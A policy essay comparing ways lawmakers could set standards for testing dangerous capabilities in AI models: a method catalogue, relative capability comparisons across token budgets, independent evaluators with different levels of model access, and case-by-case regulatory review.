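Suppose a small company has spent $200,000 modifying a free model. The catalogue's hacking tests cover 500 tasks with ten runs each. They would cost $50,000 at the average of $10 a run, and $300,000 at $60 a run, which is more than the company spent on the model.

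The EU's definition of BAT would not excuse a small testing budget, and there is good reason to be at least as strict in AI capability testing. Testing a model on a small budget does not make it less dangerous, because anyone who downloads it can spend as much as they like on it.

Paragraph 2 offers a cheaper option, based on what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower than a model that developers have already judged safe enough to release, it is probably safe enough too. The Forum considers this usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. However, comparing models at only one token budget can be misleading, because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. Two models might both solve 20% of the tasks with one million tokens, while at 50 million the older one solves 30% and the newer one 45%. The company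 would have to compare them at two or more budgets, on perhaps 50 tasks.

If the company's model proved stronger than the older one, it would need the full tests. A public laboratory could run them, much as richer parties to the Stockholm Convention are supposed to pay the extra cost of cleaner incinerators in poorer countries. If no one will pay, the clause blocks the release. That is harsh on a small company with a harmless product, and lawmakers would probably face pressure to exempt such companies altogether. Article 55 largely avoids the issue because it probably covers so few companies.

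### Outside evaluators with full access

Lawmakers could skip the catalogue and let independent experts test each model as they see fit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access is complete and allows fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think these levels correspond to what the EU code calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

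Outside evaluators have no product to release, so they have less reason to be content with a low score. They may also try approaches that the developer did not think of. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a type of outside assessment meant to examine a developer's safety claims by different methods. No catalogue can make a reluctant developer think of new approaches, so outside evaluators are clearly better on this point.

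Evaluators need time and access, though, and often get little of either. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the 20 business days in the EU code. Full access also creates security risks, because evaluators could leak a company's secrets or carry know-how from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues believe that temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and similar precautions from other industries can keep these risks manageable, but developers would have to find staff to run them.

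Good evaluators are also scarce. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. If demand grew quickly, new, less experienced firms would enter the market, and a developer could choose the most lenient. Clients and regulators would then need a way to tell thorough tests from superficial ones. A catalogue would give them one, and the evaluators' results would supply much of its evidence, so the two ideas are more interdependent than competing.

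### Case-by-case review by a regulator

A regulator could instead examine each model's tests and decide whether they were good enough. This idea predates the current laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers and requiring licences to develop or release the most capable models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommended starting with broad principles, having regulators and outside experts closely oversee how companies apply them, and moving to specific rules as practice matures.

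The second proposal is the strongest argument against writing a catalogue into law now. A specific rule based on immature knowledge can require the wrong thing, and NIST still wrote in 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". But some methods have matured faster than others, and a catalogue can add them one at a time, so raising the budget could become a requirement while prompt design stays under a general principle.

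Case-by-case review suits a model with unusual abilities, for which no list would be adequate. But it takes a lot of skilled labour, and the EU's evaluation unit is small while the companies it supervises release new models every few months. Developers would learn what was enough only after submitting their tests, and two reviewers could reach different conclusions about similar models. A careful regulator would keep notes on which methods it had accepted and why. After a few years those notes would amount to a catalogue, but nobody outside the agency could read them or point out mistakes.

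In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would give developers more of the responsibility. They want regulation to require companies to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including that their elicitation was adequate. They also think companies cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well.

Requiring a company to defend its elicitation makes it think about its own model, whereas a company with a catalogue may think only about the methods listed. But a regulator would need something to compare that defence with. If a company declared a budget of ten million tokens adequate, the sample entry would show that other models solved another 8% of hacking tasks beyond that point. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody can yet demonstrate adequate elicitation, a developer that used every method in the catalogue would have met a minimum standard of effort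 but would still not know the most its model can do.
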